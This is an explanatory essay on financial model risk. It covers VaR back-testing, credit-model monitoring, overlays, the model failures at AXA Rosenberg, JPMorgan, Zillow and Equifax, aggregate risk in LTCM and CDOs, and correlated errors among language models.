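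The Basle Committee showed that the difference between 99% and 97% coverage matters. If trading results follow a normal curve, a VaR that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers only 97%. A bank using the smaller figure could hold far too little capital, yet its model would fall in the red zone in only about one year out of five.

More data would help, but it takes years to collect. If supervisors applied the same rule to four years of trading, a 98% model would stay in the green zone only about one time in ten, though by then the bank would have relied on it for 1,000 days.

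The test is no more likely to catch a model that gets worse partway through the year. Suppose a model works as intended for six months and then has exceptions three times as often as it should. The expected total for the year is about five, the same as for a model with 98% coverage throughout, so it would also have roughly a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

One year of data is such weak evidence that the committee rejected a single pass mark. It generally presumed that a bank in the yellow zone should hold more capital unless the bank could show that its model was sound. The current rules, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee), rename the yellow zone amber. The multiplier in the capital formula rises from 1.50 in the green zone to between 1.70 and 1.92 in amber and 2.00 in red. This seems a sensible response to uncertain evidence,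 because a suspicious result raises the bank's capital requirement before anyone has proved that the model is wrong.

The count also ignores the timing and size of losses. Five exceptions in one week put a model in the same zone as five spread over the year, even though the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. A loss just above the VaR counts the same as one ten times as large. Fees can also hide an exception. If a desk loses $12 million on its positions but earns $3 million in fees, its net loss of $9 million does not exceed a VaR of $10 million. The committee therefore urged banks to run a second test using the results they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

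Lenders can test a model on thousands of borrowers rather than 250 trading days, but those borrowers all live through the same economy. If unemployment rises, many of them will miss payments together, so a thousand loans made in the same month provide much less information than a thousand independent trials. One year of lending shows how a model performs in only one set of economic conditions.

### Early signs from new loans

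The early-warning measures described earlier need a baseline. The OCC explained in its 2021 examiner handbook, since withdrawn, that a good early-warning analysis compares a model's first months in use with the same months in an earlier sample, such as the development data.

Suppose 4% of the borrowers in the development data missed a payment in their first three months. The lender would expect about 40 such borrowers in its January group of 1,000. If it finds 60 at the end of March, luck is a poor explanation, because a count that high would occur less than one time in 500 if nothing had changed and the borrowers were independent. This evidence comes nine months sooner than a full year's count of 30 defaults against an expected 20, and it is stronger because missed payments are more common than defaults. In the earlier loan example, the loans made by the end of March would lead to 30 unpredicted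 defaults, compared with 120 for those made by the end of December.

A growing lender needs to compare loans of the same age. New borrowers have had little time to default, so rapid growth lowers the default rate across all loans, even if each month's new loans are worse than the previous month's. A manager who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that the model was improving.

Early warnings are reliable only if missed payments still lead to default as often as they used to. If the lender starts offering a two-month payment holiday, early missed payments will fall, but the eventual number of defaults may not.

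Even a bank that has all the loan outcomes can miss a model's decline if it tests only how well the model ranks borrowers. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* trained models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and applied them to loans from 2016. The share of loans that defaulted rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with a 62% to 66% chance of giving a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. But their predicted probabilities of default were now off by 7 or 8 percentage points on average. A single upward adjustment to all the predictions removed most of the error, but the researchers needed the 2016 outcomes to calculate its size.

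The reason defaults rose is less clear. The data include only loans that had ended, and loans that default often end sooner than loans repaid in full. Some 2016 loans may have been missing because their borrowers were still paying on time, which would make that year look worse than it was. A lender that calculates default rates from finished loans can overstate recent defaults for the same reason.

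The researchers also altered some of the 2016 outcomes to see whether their tests would detect a change in which kinds of borrower defaulted. The tests clearly detected the change only when 9.2% of the outcomes were different, and only for one of the three kinds of model. They did not reliably detect changes of 1.5% or 4.6%, even with almost 300,000 loans.

Research on credit models has often ignored the delay before a loan's outcome is known, by giving a model all past outcomes as soon as it needs them. *PaMIR* (2026), an open benchmark built from public credit data, includes a more realistic test. The model scores each loan as it arrives, and developers can retrain it only on loans whose outcomes would have been available by then. However, the final result measures only how well the model ranks borrowers.

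### Applicants the bank refused

The missing outcomes of refused applicants matter most when a lender changes its standards. Suppose the lender receives 1,500 applications a month and accepts 1,000. Its back-tests cover only those 1,000. If it relaxes its standards to accept 1,200, it has no repayment records for people like the extra 200. The model may be badly wrong about them, even if its past results look good.

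Banks sometimes estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add these guesses to the training data, a practice called reject inference. The guesses are usually based on accepted applicants, so they are least reliable for the refused applicants who differ most from the accepted ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found that reject inference is difficult and has only modest potential to improve a credit model. Its experiments suggest that lenders gain more by correcting how they evaluate a model. In those experiments, using a corrected evaluation to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%.

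When loan officers override the model and approve applicants it would reject, the bank can see whether those applicants repay. But the officers presumably saw something reassuring in them, so this group may be safer than the other applicants the model rejects. The random sample mentioned earlier would give better evidence.

Banks already sample in this way to look for money laundering, where nobody knows the true amount of suspicious activity. According to the OCC, banks commonly review by hand a sample of the transactions that their detection system did not flag. This is much cheaper than making test loans, because the transactions have already taken place.

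### Challenger models

When a bank has too few outcomes for a proper back-test, it can compare the model with a second one, which bankers often call a challenger. In 2011, the Federal Reserve mentioned relying on other models as one possible response to such a limitation, along with restricting the model's use or adjusting its output. Developers typically build the challenger alongside the main model, and the bank runs both on the same applicants.

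If the main model predicts a default rate of 2% and the challenger predicts 2.8%, reviewers should find out why. The challenger may use more recent data, or it may be a worse model. The disagreement doesn't show which forecast is right, but reviewers can investigate it long before the loans are repaid or default.

Agreement between a model and its challenger is harder to interpret. In 2011 the supervisors warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Two models trained on the same five years of low unemployment will probably both underestimate defaults in a recession. A challenger that relies on different data is more useful, even if it is slightly less accurate overall.

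The comparison with real outcomes is also somewhat unfair to the challenger, because the bank knows what happened only to applicants the main model accepted. If the challenger would have accepted 80 applicants the main model rejected, and all of them would have repaid, the bank has no record of it. One solution is to let the challenger decide a small random share of applications, so the bank can see how each model's own choices turn out.

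In 2011, supervisors asked banks that adjust a model to compare the results of both the old and new versions with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, its developers probably needed to change it further before it replaced the old one.

### Overlays that hide the decline

A bank that knows its model is too optimistic but doesn't have time to rebuild it can add an overlay, an adjustment based on judgement. If the model forecasts a default rate of 2% and managers expect 2.5%, they add half a percentage point. This is often reasonable, particularly after a sudden event with no equivalent in the data used to build the model.

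An overlay can also hide how much worse the model has become. In the following example, managers increase the overlay each year and happen to get the total exactly right.

| Year | Model's forecast | Overlay | Final forecast | Actual default rate | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.5 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.5 |

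A back-test of the final forecast would find no error in any year, even though the model's own error has tripled. The bank now depends on the managers' judgement, which may be excellent but which nobody has validated as a model. If the bank applies the overlay only to its reserves, it may still approve and price individual loans using the original 2% forecast.

The OCC handbook dealt with this fairly well by saying that banks should show results with and without adjustments and back-test the overlays. The 2026 guidance is much less specific. The Federal Reserve and OCC list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected, but they don't ask banks to report what the model would have forecast without the overlay. A bank that looks only at its final forecasts could therefore keep a failing model for years.

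## What do failures inside single firms show?

AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm in California, used a faulty model for more than two years before anyone there noticed, and its chairman then told the staff who knew to keep quiet. It is one of four firms whose failures are on the public record. The others are JPMorgan Chase, a bank; Zillow, a property website that bought and resold houses; and Equifax, which sells credit scores to lenders. Only JPMorgan was subject to the 2011 guidance, but the other three depended on models at least as heavily.

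### AXA Rosenberg's decimals

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money using a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies by their earnings and valuation. Another estimated risk, including common risks, which affect many shares at once, for example because the companies are in the same industry or country. An optimiser then balanced the ratings against the risk estimates and recommended a portfolio.

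The error was in the code that linked the risk estimates to the optimiser. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account. Some parts of the risk model sent figures as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A 5% risk sent as 0.05 would have looked a hundred times smaller than one sent as 5. The optimiser therefore gave almost no weight to risks common to many shares, and could fill a portfolio with shares from one industry as if they were unlikely to fall together.

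The code went into use in April 2007 with a new version of the risk model. Two programmers had written most of it, and nobody independent checked their work. The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error. This is not very surprising, because a simulated portfolio can earn a plausible return even if the optimiser ignores some of its inputs.

Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much of certain industries, as one would expect from a model that ignored industry risk. But a financial crisis had begun in 2007, so poor returns were easy to explain in other ways. Secrecy also made the error harder to find, because only a small, informal "micro group" of trusted employees could see all the code, and none of them had compliance duties. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that investment firms often isolate their models from compliance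 and risk staff to protect trade secrets, according to aiCIO's *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch*.

In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the risk model compared it with the existing one and got results he didn't expect. In effect, he was using the new version as a challenger. He traced the difference to the missing conversion and proposed fixing it immediately.

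Barr Rosenberg, the chairman, disagreed. He had co-founded the firm, written the original model and controlled 21% of the company, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He told the staff to leave the error until the new version was ready and not to mention it to anyone, including the global chief investment officer. Meanwhile, a London team that reported to that officer was testing the model because of the clients' complaints. The team discussed its findings with the employee who had discovered the error and had been told not to mention it.

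| Date | What happened | Time since the error entered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | The faulty code goes into use | |
| June 2009 | An employee finds the error | 26 months |
| Early September 2009 | Colleagues admit it to the London team | 29 months |
| 24 September 2009 | A committee approves a fix for US portfolios | 29 months |
| Late October to early November 2009 | Staff fix the other portfolios | About 31 months |
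| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive | 31 months |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells the SEC, whose examiners have just arrived | 35 months |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients | 36 months |

Some members of the committee that approved the fix did not know the error existed. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Other staff were still telling clients that market volatility was to blame.

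The error cost clients about $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, or roughly $357,000 each. Consultants estimated this figure by working out how much extra common risk each portfolio had carried each month, how that risk had affected its return, and how the differences compounded. Some of the other 813 portfolios may have gained, since holding too much of one industry raises returns when that industry does well. Because gains in some portfolios can offset losses in others, this kind of error is hard to spot in average results.

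AXA Rosenberg and Rosenberg himself settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the industry. According to the SEC (2012), these were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

The firm had controls that should have worked. Its policy required staff to tell senior managers about any control failure that had cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The eventual loss was more than 8,600 times the lower figure. But applying these thresholds required an estimate of the loss, and the SEC found that the research unit had made only rudimentary attempts to produce one. The firm told clients that its investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. It also told them that its internal controls covered the research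 unit, although the internal audit programme did not include the unit.

The employee who found the error understood the model and argued for the right correction, but he lacked the influence that effective challenge requires. A senior executive wanted the chief executive to know, but he had no more success at the time. The SEC later declined to take action against him, partly because he had wanted the chief executive informed.

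### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

JPMorgan's chief investment office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 a trader in its London office built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called him the London Whale. The bank's task force reported on the resulting losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a longer report that March.

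At the end of January 2012, nine months after the new guidance came out, the office adopted a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. One of its spreadsheets calculated how much certain credit rates moved from one day to the next. The developer had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum.

Suppose a rate rose from 100 to 110. Dividing the change by the average, 105, correctly gives about 9.5%, whereas dividing it by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every measured change and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

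When the model came into use, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. The office had expected the new method to produce a lower figure anyway, so the formula does not necessarily account for the whole drop. The task force concluded that the formula had probably reduced the VaR, but it could not establish by how much.

The fall in VaR should have prompted questions, but it was convenient because both the office and the bank as a whole had exceeded their VaR limits in January, and the new model brought the figures back down without any need to sell. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had led the bank's model reviewers to speed up and may have made them readier to overlook flaws. The reviewers also accepted only limited back-testing.

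The reviewers had noticed the weakness that led to the error. CFO reported that they described the calculation, which staff did on spreadsheets, as "error prone". The bank put the model into use anyway and never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

The office's managers stopped the trading in March, and losses eventually led the bank to re-examine the model in May. On 10 May the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model, and its staff found the faulty formula only after the decision to switch back. The new model had been in use for just over three months. The bank had first reported the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million, which it corrected to $129 million using the old model.

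Better back-testing could have given an earlier warning. The office used a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on one day in twenty. If the reported figure is half what it should be and results follow a normal curve, losses exceed it on about one day in five. Over 72 trading days, roughly the time the model was in use, there would be about 15 such days instead of four. Even a month of results might have raised doubts, though a fast-growing position could become much larger in that time.

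The trades lost about $6 billion. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) puts part of the blame on the formula, which seems fair if that part is small. The loss came from the position, which a low VaR made easier to keep. But the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers did not respond by cutting the position. One more breach, of a correctly calculated VaR, might not have changed their minds.

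The office's risk controls were weak in other ways. According to CFO, its risk committee seldom met, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's chief risk officer was newly appointed and still learning the job. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC each entered into a consent order with the bank, a binding agreement to correct its failings. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required changes matched the task force's recommendations.

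Under the 2026 definition, a bank could argue that a sheet of divisions like this one is excluded as simple arithmetic, even though it feeds into a VaR model.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow is best known for its online estimates of house values. In 2018 it began buying houses through a business called Zillow Offers, which renovated and resold them. To decide what to offer an owner, Zillow had to predict what the house would sell for several months later.

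By autumn 2021, Zillow had paid too much for thousands of houses. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow lost about $304 million that quarter on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

This error has no clear starting date. The worst purchases were probably those of mid-2021, when house prices were rising very quickly and the rise would have hidden any overpayment. Suppose a company pays $416,000 for a house worth $400,000, overpaying by $16,000. If prices rise by 8% before it sells, it gets $432,000 and appears to have bought well. If prices don't move, it loses $16,000 before any costs. Zillow told shareholders that its forecasts had missed in both directions. Earlier in the year it had earned more than it expected on the houses it sold, and a company has less reason to investigate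 a forecasting error that makes it money.

Zillow also bought houses much faster than it learned how they would sell. In the third quarter it bought 6,648 more houses than it sold. At that quarter's rate of sales, it would have needed more than six months to sell those extra houses.

Zillow found the problem itself but first gave the public a different explanation. In October it stopped signing contracts to buy houses for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it announced that it was closing the business. About a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees lost their jobs in the closure. Zillow also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had agreed to buy but not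 yet taken over. Like the lender that withdraws a bad model in December, it was still bound by its earlier commitments.

Zillow's managers blamed the forecasts. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said in a statement from Zillow Group (2021) that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, prices had proved too hard to forecast more than about six months ahead, and the business needed too much capital. This account is plausible because the pandemic had disrupted the housing market, and a model trained on earlier years would have had little relevant data.

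Critics blamed the managers. Press reports in November 2021 described an internal plan, nicknamed Project Ketchup, to buy more houses and catch up with a rival, partly by making higher offers. If those reports are right, some of the overpayment was deliberate. The managers had in effect put an overlay on the model that raised offers just as the forecasts became less reliable.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A poor forecast can explain why Zillow lost money on a typical house, but its managers decided how many to buy. If they had bought only as many houses in the third quarter as they sold, they would have bought 69% fewer. In his explanation, Barton also mentioned the danger of "continuing to scale" the business. The renovation backlog matters too, because Zillow had to forecast further ahead for houses that waited longer for builders. Zillow probably made a loss mainly because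 of the model, but the loss was probably as large as it was mainly because of the managers' decisions.

Zillow could back-test its forecasts because every sale gave it a price to compare with the forecast. It could also limit the damage simply by buying fewer houses until more of the earlier ones had sold. It did so in October, after a quarter in which it had bought more than three houses for each one it sold.

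### Equifax's scores

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records and sell reports and scores to lenders. In March 2022, a coding error on one of its old servers began to produce wrong scores. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Equifax planned to replace the server with a cloud system. The formula behind the scores may have been sound.

The error lasted from 17 March to 6 April, according to Equifax's *Credit Scores*, a page of advice for consumers. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, warned its clients that about 12% of the scores released in that period might be wrong.

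A lender had little chance of noticing the errors, because a score of 690 that should be 715 looks like any other 690. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* reports that the errors went in both directions, sometimes by more than 20 points. They could therefore partly cancel out in the lender's statistics.

If a lender sorts its applicants into five equal bands by score, and 12% of the applicants in each band get a wrong score, half of them one band too high and half one band too low, almost 10% of all applicants end up in the wrong band. The figure is below 12% because nobody can move above the top band or below the bottom one. Each band gains as many people as it loses, so it still holds exactly 20% of applicants. The population stability index, which compares only those shares, would therefore be zero. Most of the real errors were smaller than this, which would have made them even harder to see.

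The error lasted three weeks, and someone at Equifax must have found it by 6 April, when the company fixed it. Equifax began telling lenders in May, and a trade publication reported the problem in June, according to Newser's *Equifax Provided Wrong Credit Scores for Millions*. The company issued its public statement on 2 August, almost seventeen weeks after the fix, and after *The Wall Street Journal* had published a story about the error.

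Nobody has published a total for the harm. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. It also said that the "vast majority" of scores did not shift and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision (Fortune, 2022). Freddie Mac's 12% is compatible with this because it includes scores that may have been wrong by only a point or two.

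The claim about credit decisions is less certain. The effect of a 25-point shift depends on how close the applicant's score is to the lender's cutoff. Equifax didn't make the lending decisions, and it was still working with lenders to determine the effect on consumers. Some effects will never be known, because lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they turned away.

In June, Mark Begor, Equifax's chief executive, told investors that "the impact is going to be quite small" and not meaningful to Equifax. He may well have been right about the company, but the error mattered to borrowers who paid a higher interest rate because of it, and they had no way to know about it. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined Equifax $15 million over this error and failures in how it investigated consumers' disputes.

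Lenders that bought the scores had controls for vendors' models, such as comparing scores with their own loan outcomes, but those outcomes would arrive about a year too late to help with a three-week error. Equifax was in a much better position to catch it, because it could have run the same credit files through the server before and after the change and compared the results. Identical files should produce identical scores, so even a small sample would probably have exposed an error that affected 12% of scores.

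### Errors nobody saw and errors nobody reported

In all four cases, the public learned about a bad number long after people had relied on it, but the delays had different causes. Sometimes nobody knew about the error, and at other times someone knew but kept it quiet or did too little.

| Firm | Time before anyone found the error | Time from discovery to disclosure | What people inside could see earlier |
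|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | 26 months | Almost 10 months, to clients | Complaints about exposure to certain industries |
| JPMorgan | Just over 3 months | About 8 months for the formula; the bank announced the model's withdrawal at once | Error-prone spreadsheets and many breached limits |
| Zillow | Probably several months | Probably weeks | Purchases at three times the rate of sales |
| Equifax | Up to 3 weeks | About a month or more to lenders; almost 17 weeks to the public | Nothing that the company has made public |

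JPMorgan's eight months are not comparable with AXA Rosenberg's ten, because the bank had already stopped using the model and was investigating the losses, while AXA Rosenberg's clients still had money in portfolios that the error was distorting. Even at AXA Rosenberg, concealment accounts for less of the harm than the scandal suggests. The error affected the US portfolios for about 29 months, and nobody knew about it for the first 26. If the losses built up evenly, which they may not have done, about nine-tenths came before Rosenberg told anyone to keep quiet. The SEC concentrated on the concealment because misleading clients is a clear breach of the law, but a firm that wants to avoid the same loss should worry at least as much about unchecked code.

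Finding hidden errors takes better tests, but some of these can be quick. AXA Rosenberg, JPMorgan and Equifax all made mistakes in carrying out calculations, which staff could have found without waiting for outcomes. Someone could have given AXA Rosenberg's optimiser a portfolio of only oil companies and checked whether it flagged the concentration. At JPMorgan, one calculation by hand would have exposed the error in the formula. Zillow's problem was harder, because staff could not have learned what a house would sell for in six months by checking the code.

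More testing doesn't fix an error that someone has already found. By July 2009 an AXA Rosenberg employee had found the error in the firm's model and needed a way to reach the chief executive or the board without going through Rosenberg. In its settlement the firm agreed to set up an anonymous reporting system and to make the head of the research unit report to the chief executive. Both changes address that need, although an anonymous system offers limited protection when only a handful of people can see the code.

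JPMorgan falls in between. Its reviewers did not see the faulty formula before the model went into use, but they saw that the process was likely to produce one. Zillow's managers may not have known that they were overpaying, but they knew how many unsold houses they had. In both firms, people had a reason to slow down before they had proof of an error, but both firms wanted to keep going. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to dispute an error in their favour. JPMorgan's low VaR helped its traders stay within their limits, and Zillow's high offers helped it buy houses.

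These cases don't show that most model errors end in large losses or that most firms hide them. People can study only the failures that came to light, and expensive, scandalous or illegal failures are more likely to do so. The cases also can't show how often a control fails, because nobody has counted the firms that had equally careless reviews but avoided trouble, or the errors that a careful reviewer stopped before launch. The records are also slanted, because AXA Rosenberg negotiated its settlement, JPMorgan investigated itself, and most of the public figures on Zillow and Equifax come from the companies.

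The error at AXA Rosenberg almost went unrecorded. Rosenberg wanted to correct it when the next version of the model replaced the old one. If the London team had not been investigating and every employee had obeyed him, a routine upgrade would have removed the error, and the clients would probably have kept blaming the market for their $217 million in losses.

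## What happens when many decisions rest on the same model?

Equifax sent its wrong scores to many lenders, so they made the same kind of mistake in the same three weeks. The combined risk from many models, or from many uses of one model, is called aggregate model risk. It can be large even when every model looks fairly safe on its own, because errors that seem unrelated may come from the same assumption, data or supplier.

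In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC called it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. They said aggregate risk can come from dependencies among models and from shared assumptions, data or methods. For example, a bank might use one model to approve mortgages, another to set reserves and a third to value houses. If all three assume that house prices will keep rising, a fall in prices will make all three wrong at once. A good model inventory would help the bank notice the shared assumption, but it covers only the bank's own models, so it can't show that five competitors rely on the same house valuations.

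### Why averaging doesn't help

Suppose ten lenders use ten different models to forecast defaults, and each forecast has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, the high and low forecasts partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is about 0.32 points. With 100 such lenders, it would be 0.10 points.

Now suppose that any two of the errors have a correlation of r. If s is the standard deviation of one error, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average of n errors is:

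variance of the average = s² × [1 + (n − 1) × r] ÷ n

The variance of the sum contains s² once for each of the n errors and r × s² once for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the result falls towards r × s² rather than zero.

| Number of forecasts | Typical error of the average if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
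| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Each error has a part that all the lenders share and a part unique to it, and averaging cancels only the unique part. The formula also gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally accurate on average, n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]. At a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts are as accurate as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more forecasts can never raise that figure above 3.3.

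The correlation between models' errors is hard to estimate in calm periods. While house prices rise steadily, an assumption that they will keep rising causes no errors, so models that share it may appear independent.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. Its partners included well-known finance economists. The fund typically looked for two similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the other and waited for the gap to close. It returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by US financial regulators in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. It held more than 60,000 trades across North America, Europe and Asia.

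On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Frightened investors moved into safe assets that they could sell easily, and the gaps LTCM had expected to close widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44% of its capital. In September, fourteen firms that feared the effects of LTCM defaulting put in about $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund.

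LTCM had diversified across markets but was "not very well diversified as to strategy", as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets put it. Most of its trades were versions of the same bet. Even if the correlation between each pair of trades is only 0.1, 60,000 equal trades provide only about as much diversification as ten independent ones.

The regulators emphasized LTCM's borrowing more than its models. At the end of August the fund had over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year. The month's loss was only about 1.4% of those assets, so with little borrowing it would have been just a bad month. But LTCM's faith in its models helps explain why it borrowed so much. The fund had maintained that its risk was similar to that of owning US shares without borrowing, and almost unrelated to share market movements.

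LTCM's lenders should have questioned its view. The regulators suggested that the lenders either accepted that view or had risk models that gave similar results. A lender with such a model would have run a separate check and still repeated the error.

### Mortgage-backed CDOs

Before the financial crisis, banks turned large pools of mortgages into bonds and divided them into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest, rated AAA, took the last. Banks then pooled lower tranches, often rated BBB, from many deals and divided this new pool into tranches too. The result was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and rating agencies gave much of it an AAA rating.

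The safety of the top tranche depended on how likely the BBB tranches were to default together. Rating agencies estimated this with a Gaussian copula, a formula that combines each asset's default probability with the correlation between assets. In the simplest version, whether an asset defaults depends partly on a factor common to the whole pool, such as the economy, and partly on a random factor specific to that asset.

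Suppose every asset in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default. The chance that more than half of them default is about 1 in 750 with a correlation of 0.3 and about 1 in 30 with a correlation of 0.8. The expected default rate is 5% in both cases, so checking the average would not reveal an incorrect correlation.

For *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) drew on 87 interviews, mostly with people in these markets. The profitable deals in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) relied on a correlation of about 0.3. Around 2006, some specialists at a rating agency calculated it from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and considered their own method simplistic.

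The default probabilities were also far too low. MacKenzie compares one rating program's assumptions with what happened to bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

| Rating | Three-year default probability assumed in June 2006 | Share of 2005–2007 bonds in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
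| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

One bad result doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, especially when all the bonds depend on the same economy. But the BBB figure could be right only if a slump this severe occurred in at most one three-year period out of 115, or about once in 345 years. House prices had last fallen across the US in the Great Depression, less than 80 years earlier.

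According to MacKenzie, more than 80% of the 2007 CDOs of this type suffered a formal event of default. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on such CDOs at $290 billion. Citigroup alone wrote down $34.1 billion.

Many people blamed the Gaussian copula formula. Meissner's *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula* cites 2009 headlines such as "The formula that felled Wall Street". MacKenzie instead emphasises how the rating agencies divided the work. One group rated the mortgage bonds, and another took those ratings as given when rating the CDOs. Both groups gave credit for diversification, although the mortgages behind each bond already came from many parts of the country and pooling the bonds added little. For CDOs made from other CDOs of corporate debt, a single group used the same formula but traced the risk back to the individual companies. These deals looked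 less profitable, and their market stayed much smaller.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a study of 916 CDOs, puts more blame on the agencies' judgement. AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than a rating agency's own model implied, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later did worst. The model's results were also more accurate than the final ratings. This is good evidence that people made the ratings worse, but the model's results could have been more accurate and still much too optimistic. The formula probably did most of its harm through the numbers people put into it, which the agencies had a reason not to question because they were competing for business.

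Reliance on ratings also removed an independent check. Specialist investors had traditionally bought the BBB tranches and had a week to analyse them. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of these tranches, and their managers often had less than a day.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Many quantitative equity funds use models to buy some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the overall market hardly affects them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful of these funds lost heavily. The press reported that individual funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

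Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, whereas its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%. With borrowing at a level Khandani and Lo considered realistic, the three-day loss would have been just over a quarter of a fund's capital. The strategy then gained 5.92% on 10 August, and funds that had cut their positions to stop the losses missed part of the recovery.

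Khandani and Lo tentatively concluded that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Those funds then cut their positions too, which added to the losses. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) attributed the losses to funds reducing their positions from July onwards and, from 8 August, to a temporary withdrawal of the money that normally takes the other side of such trades.

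The quick recovery suggests that the models' share forecasts were still broadly right, but their risk estimates were wrong. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would be practically impossible if its estimate of the standard deviation had been sound. Khandani and Lo argued that the risk models may not have allowed for how the funds' own trading affected prices. A validator at one fund could have approved all its share forecasts and still missed the danger, which came from other funds holding the same shares.

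### Different language models, similar mistakes

A bank could try to avoid shared errors by using language models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two of the 71 models tested were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

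Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be common to all of them.

More recent studies have found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not identify which model was right.

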